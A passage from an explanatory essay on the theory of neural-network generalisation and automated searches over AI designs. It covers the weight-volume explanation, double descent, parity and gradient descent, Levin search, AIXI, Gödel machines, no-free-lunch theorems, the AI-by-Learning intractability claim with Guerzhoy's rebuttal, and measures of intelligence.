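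The exact optimiser seems to matter little, which is one reason to doubt that most of the bias comes from special properties of SGD. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained one image network with eleven gradient methods and two that do not follow the gradient. All thirteen generalised far better than a linear model. We would expect at least some of the other methods to fail if SGD's special properties were the main source of the bias.

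The main alternative places the bias in the map from weights to functions. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew weights at random and found that the probability of getting a function fell exponentially with its complexity. On this account, a network generalises because most of the weights that fit the data compute something simple, and simple functions are often right.

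In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by varying the strength of the bias. They used functions that take seven bits as input and return one bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. A function's complexity is roughly the length of its list of 128 outputs after compression. They trained fully connected networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs.

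Mingard and colleagues varied the bias by changing the spread of the random starting weights. Networks with a narrow spread generalised well when the target function was simple. Networks with a spread eight times as wide did significantly worse, although they still fitted every training example. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K, so complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. With the narrow spread, the probability of each function falls like 2^−K. This cancels the growth almost exactly, so random weights produce simple and complex functions about equally often. With the wide spread, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the number of complex ones. A preference for simplicity therefore has to be nearly as strong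 as the growth in the number of functions.

Mingard and colleagues also predicted fairly accurately how complex the functions SGD found would be, using only the random-weight probabilities and the data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a wider spread again made generalisation worse, though those networks were too large for the full calculation.

If the map from weights to functions is the main reason networks generalise, then networks found by random guessing should generalise too. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, discarded the network if it got any training example wrong, and repeated this until one got them all right. Among the networks that fit the training data, this procedure finds each kind in proportion to the volume of weight settings it occupies. They report that, with few training examples,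 the networks found by guessing did about as well on test data as those trained by SGD.

They also showed that bad solutions exist by deliberately training small networks to get eleven training examples right and five test examples wrong. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) measured poisoned solutions like these and found that they take up significantly less volume than good ones, which would explain why ordinary training does not end up at them.

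However, the guessing experiments were tiny. The networks had somewhat over 10,000 weights, and Chiang and colleagues' slides on the work list two classes and 2 to 32 training examples. If a guessed network had an even chance of getting each of 32 labels right, it would take about four billion guesses to find one that got them all right. A bias towards simple functions improves these odds, but guessing would still take far too long to find a network that fits 50,000 images.

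Later evidence is more mixed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that some experiments found poor generalisation from random sampling while others supported the volume explanation, and that these experiments used different amounts of data. They studied networks whose weights take only two values, using a sampling method from physics to estimate how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient learning generalised better than random sampling, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. This is somewhat at odds with Chiang's results, in which the two methods performed equally well with very few examples. In matrix factorisation, a simplified model that theorists use as a test case, random sampling provably generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

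*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives the strongest theoretical support so far for the volume explanation. Madhow and Wang consider a learner that picks at random among all the weight settings that make a large network fit the data, and they assume that a much smaller network could also fit it. The large network has width W and depth D, and the small one has width w and depth d. The large network has about W²D weights, but only about wWD of them need particular values for it to copy the small one. The rest can take almost any value, so the copies occupy a relatively large volume of weight settings. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits all n training examples with probability of about e^(−εn), so with enough examples, the copies take up more volume than the bad functions that still fit. This gives a bound on the error proportional to wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors.

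For a network 1,000 wide and 10 deep, with an explanation 10 wide, wWD is 100,000, while the whole network has ten million weights. So the amount of data needed depends heavily on the size of the smallest explanation, and making the network too large increases that amount comparatively little. Madhow and Wang extend the result to data with some corrupted labels. They acknowledge that nobody could feasibly run such a learner. They study it to find out how much generalisation is possible without help from the optimiser.

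These explanations can all be partly true. Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of why some generalise better than others. The map from weights to functions seems to answer much of the first question. For the second, they expect the optimiser to matter, especially because it lets networks learn useful features, and they suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases of that sort. An outer loop mostly compares candidates that already generalise to some degree, so it addresses the second question, which the theory answers least well.

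### Large networks and old theory

The number of weights is a poor guide to overfitting. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one able to fit the data. However, as a network grows, its test error often falls, rises, then falls again, a pattern called *double descent*.

The example with two weights helps explain this. A linear model with as many weights as training examples usually has only one exact solution, so its weights must take whatever extreme values fit the noise. With more weights there are infinitely many exact solutions, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest. Adding weights can shorten that solution but never lengthen it, since the same signal is spread over more numbers, and test error often falls again. An outer loop that tried larger and larger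 networks and stopped when test error first rose could therefore stop just before it fell.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that none of this is peculiar to deep learning. Physicists described double descent as early as 1989, and linear models show it too. Models from the 1990s also fit random labels yet generalise when trained on real ones. Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial with terms up to x^150 and a penalty on each term that grows with its power. If the data lie on a straight line, the model fits a straight line, because using the higher powers would increase the penalty. If the data are pure noise, it uses the higher powers to fit them. Wilson calls this a *soft inductive bias*, because the model can represent nearly any function but the penalty favours simple ones when they fit the data. A hard bias would rule out the higher powers altogether.

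Wilson also thinks that old theory explains the results of Zhang and colleagues, as long as it is the right old theory. Before seeing the data, assign every possible function h a probability P(h), with higher values for simpler functions. For a score between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples. The guarantee depends on the probability, under P, of the function that training found, not on the size of the class. If P halves with each extra bit in a function's description, a trained network that compresses to a small file gets a good guarantee, however many weights it has.

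An example shows how this separates learning from memorising. Suppose a network fits the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 perfectly and can be compressed to 1,000 bytes. With 95 percent confidence, its true error is then below about 24 percent. A network that had memorised 50,000 random labels would have to store them all, which takes at least 166,000 bits, or about 21,000 bytes. The formula then gives an error limit of more than 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. Wilson reports that researchers have used a refined version of the method to guarantee an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

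The guarantee is real, but it explains less than it may seem to. It holds for any probabilities that someone fixes in advance. If P favoured some family of intricate functions, those would get the same guarantee whenever they fitted the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* objects to simplicity explanations on related grounds, since they lack a proof that connects the simplicity of an individual model to its generalisation. What makes the bias towards simplicity useful is presumably that the data people care about come from fairly simple regularities. That is a fact about the world, and no theorem about learning alone could establish it. (The no-free-lunch theorems make the same point about all possible data.)

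Simple solutions can also fail on new data. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that a simple solution to a hard problem is likely to be a shortcut, such as relying on a superficial feature that happens to go with the right answer in one set of images. Such a shortcut works on held-out images from the same source but fails on images from other sources. In all of the experiments above, "new data" means data of the same kind as the training set, and the theorems also assume this.

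Wilson thinks deep networks are special in some ways, above all because they learn their own features. One example is judging which way a face is turned. Photographs of two people looking in the same direction can differ greatly pixel by pixel, so a method with a fixed measure of similarity needs examples close to every angle. A network can learn an internal measure under which the two photographs are close, and may then correctly judge an angle far from any in its training examples. Nobody quite knows why networks are so good at this. Wilson also counts their ability to learn from material in the input as still distinctive.

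If theory could predict how well a design would generalise, an outer loop could skip many of its training runs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a theory is beginning to emerge from the study of training, and proposes the name "learning mechanics". Its evidence includes simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, and theories that separate the effect of hyperparameters from the rest of training. The effect of step size is a simple example of what this work studies. In the example with two weights, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 5η, so any step size above 0.4 makes the error grow. The limit depends on how sharply the loss curves. In real networks the curvature changes during training, and descent with efficient step sizes often runs at the edge of instability. But the paper is a position paper about a young field, and for now training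 and testing a new design is the only dependable way to find out how well it generalises.

### What descent cannot see

Gradient descent fails to learn some functions that are short to describe and easy to learn by other means. The standard example is *parity*. The input is a string of n random bits, and a hidden rule selects some of the positions. The label is "odd" if the selected positions contain an odd number of ones and "even" otherwise. There are 2^n possible rules.

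In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the gradient is almost the same whichever rule produced the labels. With labels of +1 and −1 and a squared-error loss, the slope for a weight w is proportional to the average of (f − h) × ∂f/∂w over all inputs, where f is the network's output and h is the hidden rule. The rule affects this slope only through the average of h × ∂f/∂w, which measures how strongly h correlates with ∂f/∂w, a function that doesn't depend on h.

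Any two parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and no function can correlate strongly with many of them. A function's squared correlations with all 2^n rules add up to no more than its average square. For a typical rule, the part of the slope that depends on the rule is therefore smaller than the size of ∂f/∂w by a factor of about 2^(n/2). With 60 bits, that factor is about a billion, and distinguishing such a small signal from sampling noise would take on the order of 2^60 examples. The proof holds for any architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help.

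Ordinary algebra solves the same problem easily. Each example is an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and slightly more than 60 examples are usually enough to work out the rule by elimination. Parity also shows the risk of relying too much on simplicity, because the rule fits in 60 bits, but random weights hardly ever produce it and descent doesn't find it. The result of Valle-Pérez and colleagues sets an upper limit on the probability of complex functions, so simple functions can be rare too.

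*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the problem to any class of targets that are nearly pairwise independent, and to any regular architecture and loss. But it also notes that a carefully chosen distribution of inputs can make the gradient informative again. In the parity problem, for example, if ones are rare, most strings contain only one or two of them, so each selected position has a visible effect of its own. Researchers have used a similar trick to attack a problem that some modern encryption relies on. A candidate's training data can therefore determine whether gradient descent works at all.

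Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon's *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) seems to contradict all of this. It shows that SGD can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn, including parity, if the network it trains is specially constructed and of manageable size. Their earlier *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) pointed out that the proof about uninformative gradients does not rule out learning parity by SGD, and that suitable starting weights would probably allow it.

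Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they concern different gradients and different networks. The gradient averaged over many random inputs contains almost no information about the rule, but the gradient from a single example still depends on that example's label. A network built for the purpose can use the updates to store examples in its weights and then run elimination, or any other algorithm, on them. In such a network, SGD does little more than store data, because the people who set the starting weights have already supplied the learning method.

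This means that a network that learns parity by gradient descent exists, so a sufficiently rich space of designs would contain it. But the hard part of the problem is now finding that design, which the outer loop would have to do.

### Design choices without slopes

The outer loop can't use gradient descent for most design choices, because a gradient describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change, and many designs don't allow one. A network can't have 4.01 layers, for example, and changing one character in the training code may do nothing, crash the program, or turn it into a different method. The score can also be a problem, because the percentage of a thousand test images that a network gets right stays the same under a small enough change, then jumps when one answer flips. The inner loop avoids this problem because its loss changes smoothly with the weights.

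Some settings, such as the step size or the strength of a penalty, vary continuously. In principle, a program could find their slopes by running backpropagation through an entire training run, but it would have to store or recompute every step, which takes a lot of memory or computation. Small differences early in training can also grow over thousands of steps, until the slope is enormous and is accurate only very close to the current setting.

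Designers can sometimes replace a hard constraint with a soft one. Wilson gives the example of convolution, which forces a network to treat all parts of an image alike. A designer could instead penalise a fully connected network for departing from convolution, so that the strength of the penalty replaces a yes-or-no decision. In the cases Wilson cites, soft constraints often worked as well as hard ones, and better where the constraint was only approximately true. Differentiable architecture search also turns discrete options into continuous ones. But people must first list the options and fit them all into one trainable network, so the search can't propose a kind of part that nobody has thought of.

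Gradient descent may owe much of its success to a slower search by people. The forum post *thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* argues that such a crude method ought to be hopeless on a general problem with so many dimensions, and that it works because people keep adjusting architectures and hyperparameters until it does. The post describes itself as speculative, but the claim is plausible. Those people had no gradient for their choices and relied on experience and insight, which an automated outer loop starts without. Random trials may be good enough if the loop only has to set a dozen numbers, but if it has to rewrite several thousand lines of training code, almost every random change will break something.

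## Theorems about what a search can and cannot find

An outer loop can be guaranteed to find a program that solves a given problem, even without gradients, as long as such a program exists and the search has unlimited time. Theorists have known how to build such a search since the 1970s. Other theorems seem to suggest the opposite, and in 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claimed to have proved that machine learning cannot produce human-level AI in any realistic amount of time.

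### Trying every program

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method, *universal search*, for any problem whose solutions a computer can check. Finding the factors of a large number is an example, because multiplying them together shows whether they are right. Running the possible programs one after another would not work, since many programs never stop and the search would get stuck on the first of these. Levin's method runs them side by side and gives shorter programs more time:

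1. Write every possible program as a string of bits, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. (This keeps the shares in the next step from adding up to more than the whole.)
2. In round k, spend at most 2^k steps in total. A program of ℓ bits gets 2^(k−ℓ) of them, so each extra bit halves its share.
3. Check whatever the programs put out, and stop if it solves the problem.
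4. Otherwise begin round k + 1, which doubles every share.

Suppose a 3-bit program solves the problem in 4 steps, counting the check. In round 5 it gets 2^(5−3) = 4 steps, so the search ends by the end of that round, after at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 steps. In general, if some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, the search takes less than 4 × 2^ℓ × t. The factor 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the size of the numbers to be factored. Theorists usually ignore constant factors like this, and by that standard Levin's search is as fast as the best possible program, even if nobody knows what that program is.

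The factor is too large for the search to be practical. For a 100-bit program, about twelve characters of text, it is 2^100, or roughly 1.3 × 10^30. If the program needs a million steps, which a laptop would finish in well under a second, the search needs about 10^36 steps. A machine that performed 10^18 steps per second would take some 40 billion years, around three times the age of the universe.

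A search over AI designs would do worse, because running and scoring one design takes much more than a million steps. Suppose it takes 10^26 FLOP, about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Cotra's figure for all of evolution, 10^41 FLOP, is 10^15 times as much, or about 2^50 times. With that much compute, Levin's search could be relied on to find only designs of up to about 50 bits, or six characters.

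However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a one-word command for "train a standard network by gradient descent", a good design might be quite short. Changing the language changes every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits. Theorists usually ignore this difference, but saving 30 bits makes the search about a billion times faster. People could therefore use their knowledge to make such a search practical, by supplying a language in which promising designs are short or an order of trials that puts them early. Levin's theorem places no limit on how much that can help, but it does require a reliable way to check a solution, and nobody has one for general intelligence.

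### An ideal agent

In 2000, Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that would do well in almost any environment. The agent repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. Hutter assumes that some computer program, possibly a randomized one, could generate the environment's responses. He also assumes that the reward arrives as a number from outside, that the agent thinks outside the environment it acts on, and that it has unlimited computing power.

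Before each action, AIXI considers every program that would have produced exactly what it has observed so far, given the actions it took. It gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. If the agent has seen 1, 1, 1, 1, for instance, then a 10-bit program for "always 1" gets about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit program for "four 1s, then 0s". A way of behaving, π, then has the value

V(π) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × R(q, π)

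where the sum runs over all the programs q that fit the past, and R(q, π) is the total future reward if q is the true environment. AIXI behaves in the way with the highest value, and updates the list of programs after each observation.

No computer can carry this out, because some programs run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Hutter therefore defined a time-bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only decision-making programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXI*tl* admits only programs that come with a proof that their estimates are never too high, and then takes the action from the program with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that it does at least as well as any program that meets these conditions. But it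 needs on the order of t × 2^l steps for every action, so with l = 100 it would run about 10^30 programs before each move.

AIXI shows that a good general design can be short. Its definition fits on a line or two, and the difficulty is entirely in running it. It also shows how much a preference for short programs can achieve by itself, at least in theory, provided the preference suits the world. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of programming language can ruin AIXI. The language can give great weight to environments in which any departure from one fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. The agent then sticks to the routine and never learns that its belief about the environment was wrong.

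AIXI describes the target of a search over designs, but it gives the outer loop no low-compute way to tell which of two runnable designs is closer to that target.

### Changes that come with a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, is an automated search in which the system being redesigned also runs the search. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and the reward it is supposed to maximise. Part of the program searches for a proof that new code would earn more expected reward than keeping the old code, and the machine rewrites itself only when it finds one.

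If the machine keeps its old code, it continues to look for something better, so the proof must show that making this change now is better than waiting for any alternative the search might find later. Schmidhuber therefore argues that the machine cannot get stuck on a minor improvement, unlike a search that accepts any change with a slightly higher score. The rewrite may alter any part of the code, including the part that looks for proofs, so the machine meets his strict standard for meta-learning.

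Proofs of this kind are almost impossible to obtain. To prove that a different step size will help a network learn, the machine would need axioms about the data it will encounter and a theory that predicts from those axioms how well the network will generalise. People don't have such a theory even for networks they built. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic also leaves some true statements unprovable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and these might include the statement that some excellent change is an improvement. A Gödel machine could therefore run indefinitely without accepting a single change.

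The obvious remedy is to accept test results instead of proofs, which makes the search practical but gives up the guarantee. In the digit example, four layers beat eight by ten images in a thousand, which is a decent reason to choose four but not a proof. The Gödel machine leaves open whether a long series of such imperfect decisions would reliably improve a system or let errors build up.

### No free lunch

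Levin, Hutter and Schmidhuber all needed an assumption, either a preference for short programs or axioms about the environment. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem for learning, from the 1990s, shows what happens without one. A simple example uses functions that take three bits as input and return one bit. There are eight possible inputs, so there are 2^8 = 256 such functions.

Suppose a learner has seen that the inputs 000, 001, 010 and 011 give 0 and that 100 gives 1. The three unseen inputs, 101, 110 and 111, could each give either answer, so 2^3 = 8 of the 256 functions agree with everything observed. On each unseen input, four of the eight return 0 and four return 1.

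A learner might naturally guess that the output copies the first bit, and so predict 1 for all three unseen inputs. Of the eight functions, one makes all three predictions correct, three make two correct, three make one correct, and one makes none correct. The average is 1.5 correct out of three. A learner that predicts 0 for all three has the same average, and so does one that tosses a coin. The result is the same for any five observations, and for functions of this sort with more bits. If all functions are equally likely, no learner beats chance on inputs it has not seen.

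Wolpert and William Macready published a version for search in 1997, and it applies directly to an outer loop. Suppose there are four designs, each of which either works or doesn't, and the search has time to test two. The four designs can turn out in 16 ways, and in 12 of them a given pair contains at least one that works. So the search succeeds three times in four, whichever pair it tests. Choosing the second design based on the first result doesn't help, because that result carries no information about the other designs. More generally, averaged over all possible assignments of scores to designs, every method that never tests the same design twice does equally well, including one that moves away from high scores.

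The premise that every function is equally likely is very strange. A simple count shows that fewer than one function in 500 can have a description even ten bits shorter than the full list of its outputs. A world drawn evenly from all functions would therefore be almost pure noise, where experience is no guide to the future. By contrast, photographs and text compress a great deal, and the laws of physics let people predict many events from a few measurements.

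In 2001, Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed that the no-free-lunch result for search holds, on an even average over a set of possible score assignments, if and only if shuffling the scores among the designs always gives another assignment in the set. If this condition held for the digit reader, a five-layer network would be as likely to get the score of some absurd design as to score close to the 97 percent that four layers achieved. People who have trained networks would not expect that, because similar designs tend to have similar scores. When shuffling can give an assignment outside the set, some search methods do better on average than others.

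So the theorem shows that an outer loop with no assumptions is hopeless, which should trouble anyone who wants to automate every human choice. It doesn't show that an automated search for general-purpose AI must fail, because it leaves open the practical question of how much structure the scores of AI designs have and whether the search exploits it. Similarity between the scores of neighbouring designs may help a great deal when the loop adjusts depths and step sizes, and much less when it rewrites code.

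### The AI-by-Learning theorem

One could try to avoid the no-free-lunch theorems by assuming that a reasonably short program produced the data. A learner then has a pattern to find, but may still be unable to find it quickly. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious claim about AI based on this difficulty. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they have proved that building human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation needed grows far faster than the complexity of the situations involved.

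Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than real engineers do. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in different situations. She may use any learning method, including methods not yet invented, so the theorem also covers an automated search over designs. She also knows that a suitable program exists, because van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a form of computation.

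The *AI-by-Learning* problem puts this into mathematics:

- A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour is a string of m bits. B is the set of all behaviours.
- For each situation, some of the behaviours, B_s, are ones a person might show.
- A distribution D gives the probability of each pair of situation and behaviour. The engineer can sample from D.
- She must find a program A of at most K bits. Its language must be able to express at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or something equivalent.

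Her program succeeds if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

when situations come from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour would be a human one, so A only has to beat random choice by ε(n). Her method need not work every time either, but only with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get longer, provided they shrink no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². With two possible behaviours, one of them right, and situations of 1,000 bits, a program that was right 50.0001 percent of the time would pass. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar this low on purpose, since a proof that even this is too hard would cover every more demanding goal.

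The proof is a *reduction*, meaning it shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve *Perfect-vs-Chance*, a problem that complexity theorists believe has no fast solution. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is a set of samples from a distribution of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does better than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For strings of 10,000 bits and c = 1/2, that margin over 1/2 is 2^−100, which in practice is no better than chance. The task is to say which of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is *NP-hard*, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and circuit design for which people have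 sought fast methods for decades without success.

Now suppose that a fast learning method M solved AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K = k.
2. Let M learn a program from the samples, and test that program on fresh ones.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
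4. If it clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M will eventually produce a program that beats chance, because solving AI-by-Learning requires it. If none exists, no program M produces can clearly beat chance. So M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. The contradiction depends on the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

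Van Rooij and colleagues argue that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that systems that look human-like are "decoys" that careful testing will expose. They extend this to single capacities such as language and perception. They also rule out building a mind from separately learned parts, because a fast way to learn the parts and combine them would be a fast way to learn the whole.

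Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, gave a narrower version in which the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Every practical learning method relies on additional assumptions, so this version is much easier to accept and has much less bearing on what engineers can do. But van Rooij and Guest have kept to the broad claim. They restated it in 2026 in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, in an article that warns psychologists not to use AI systems in place of human thinking. They write there that the Sun will die out before machine learning creates AGI. Radboud University announced the article in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*.

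### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof has a gap at its first step. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it is whatever distribution the instance of Perfect-vs-Chance contains. A method that learned human behaviour perfectly might be useless on those other distributions. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

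The theorem covers tasks that no person could learn, as an example from encryption shows. The situations are encrypted messages, and the correct behaviour is to report the first bit of the original message. A short program that contains the key does this perfectly, so the task meets the formal conditions. But if the cipher is secure, no fast method could learn the task from examples, and neither could a person. The theorem requires Dr. Ingenia's method to succeed on tasks like this one, though her goal was only to imitate people. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved a worst-case result, that no fast method can learn *every* distribution that a small, efficient program could predict, if the usual belief about NP-hardness is right.

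One way to repair the argument would be to restrict D to human-like distributions and show that those are also hard to learn. Guerzhoy sees two basic barriers. One is that nobody has a precise definition of "human-like". A loose definition might include ciphers again, while a strict one might leave a single distribution, that of actual people. NP-hardness has no meaning for a single fixed case, because it describes how difficulty grows over an infinite family of cases. The other barrier is that a proof would have to show that no available learner has an inductive bias that suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy presents this as a problem for a corrected proof, not as the original mistake.

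A different repair would be to prove that some subset of human behaviour is hard. Guerzhoy objects that someone would then have to define the subset. It would also have to cover nearly everything people do, because the bar for success is low. Suppose nine situations in ten were as hard as breaking a cipher, with two possible behaviours in each, and the tenth was easy. A learner that guessed in the hard situations and got the easy ones right would be correct 55 percent of the time, comfortably above chance.

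The argument would also rule out something that machines already do. The proof would work equally well if the situations were photographs and the behaviours were the labels people give them, so it would show that no fast method can learn to label photographs even slightly better than chance. But networks do this routinely. For example, all three that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10's true labels did far better than guessing.

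Van Rooij and colleagues' paper contains two possible answers, but neither seems to work. The first is that an intractable problem may be solvable when n is small. But a CIFAR-10 image takes 32 × 32 × 3 × 8 = 24,576 bits, and a method whose work doubled with every extra bit would have failed long before that. They could reply that no fixed image size tests a claim about growth, but the situations people face are also limited in size, so this reply would exempt human-level AI from the theorem too. The second answer is that AI systems behave differently from people under rigorous tests. That is often true, and it matters for psychology, but the theorem's standard is set just above chance, and a system can meet it while making many mistakes that no person would. A language model meets it easily in conversation, since a random string of bits is hardly ever a sensible reply to a question. Yet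 van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet even this standard. Their 2026 article repeats the theorem without addressing Guerzhoy's objection.

Problems that are NP-hard in the worst case can often still be solved in practice. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 William Cook and colleagues found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points from a chip-design problem. They succeeded because their method could exploit the structure of that instance. Natural selection, a physical process, also produced human-like behaviour, however many resources it used.

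Part of the argument still applies to a search over designs. Hirahara's result shows that a short, efficient program can exist and still be hard to find, even if the search only needs a program barely better than guessing. Any search, however clever, will therefore need an enormous amount of computation on some problems, so Levin's factor of 2^ℓ is not just the result of a clumsy method. An outer loop has to rely on its particular problem being easier than the worst case. It also has more freedom than Dr. Ingenia, because general-purpose AI doesn't have to reproduce what people would do. For example, a chess program can win with moves no person would think of, even though it fails as an imitation of human play.

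## Choosing what to score and on which tasks

A chess program is easy to score because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. An outer loop that searches for general-purpose AI also needs a score, and it will keep any design that raises it, including ones nobody wanted. Researchers disagree about what the score should measure, and some think the search would do better without one.

### Goals as fitting problems

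A *fitting problem* has a fixed set of data or tasks, a score for how well a system does on them, and a search that changes the system until the score is good enough. Reading digits is an example. The images are fixed, the score is the percentage of correct answers, and the search can stop at 99 percent because the score measures nearly everything people want from a digit reader.

General-purpose AI is harder to put in this form. It has to handle tasks its makers did not foresee, so they can't put those tasks on the list. They could treat the list as a sample and hope that a system that does well on a thousand tasks will do well on others. The thousand test images are a sample of this kind, but they come from the same source as the digits the program will have to read later. Nobody knows how to draw a fair sample of all the work people do now and will do in the future. A long search is also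 likely to find designs that suit those thousand tasks in particular.

This objection doesn't rule out every score. A score could cover all possible tasks, weighted by some rule, or it could measure how well a system learns instead of what it can already do.

### A score over every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to cover every possible task in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. Their mathematical version has four ingredients:

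- The *agent*, π, is anything that chooses an action in the light of what it has observed so far.
- The *environment*, μ, answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. If they are biased, it may earn more by noticing.
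- The *value*, V(π, μ), is the total reward the agent can expect over its whole future. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1.
- The *complexity*, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.

The universal intelligence of the agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments that respect the limit on reward. The weights are the same as AIXI's, so AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

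The limit on reward helps compare agents that earn their rewards at different times. One agent might earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the explorer has 36 and the other agent 90, but the explorer takes the lead after 640 cycles. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. If the total is limited, each environment already determines this, because its rewards must shrink or stop at some point.

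In simple cases the formula ranks agents sensibly. The chess machine Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a fairly complex task. A crude learner that records which reward followed each action, and usually repeats the action with the best reward, scores higher because a great many environments contain some regularity it can use.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because it requires finding shortest descriptions, and programs that run forever prevent this just as they prevent running AIXI. The score is also a sum of infinitely many terms. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. Their approximation averages the rewards an agent earns in randomly generated programs that serve as environments.

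An outer loop could use an approximation of this sort, but the weights would probably make it select for the wrong things. An environment whose shortest description takes 10,000 bits, about as much as a long paragraph of text, can add at most 2^−10,000 to the score. Most jobs surely need a longer description than that, so a candidate could fail at any one of them without noticeably changing its score.

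Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. On an intelligence test, the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Some weighting is unavoidable, because no learner beats another when every possible world counts equally. But preferring simple explanations does not imply that simple environments matter most, and people who wanted a machine that could run a hospital would choose different weights.

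### Skill and what it cost

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to scores for skill because they leave out how a system acquired it. Programmers can write the skill in, as they did with Deep Blue, or supply unlimited training data. For example, a program could play a video game using a huge table of situations with a good move stored for each, copying the move from whichever entry is most similar to the current situation. With enough entries, and its makers can generate as many as they like, it will play very well, but it will still fail in any situation unlike the ones in the table. We can infer general ability from a person's skill at chess because nobody is born knowing the game, but we can't make the same inference about a machine.

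Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In slightly simplified notation, a system's intelligence over a set of tasks is the average, over those tasks, of

ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)

The terms are:

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value people place on reaching it.
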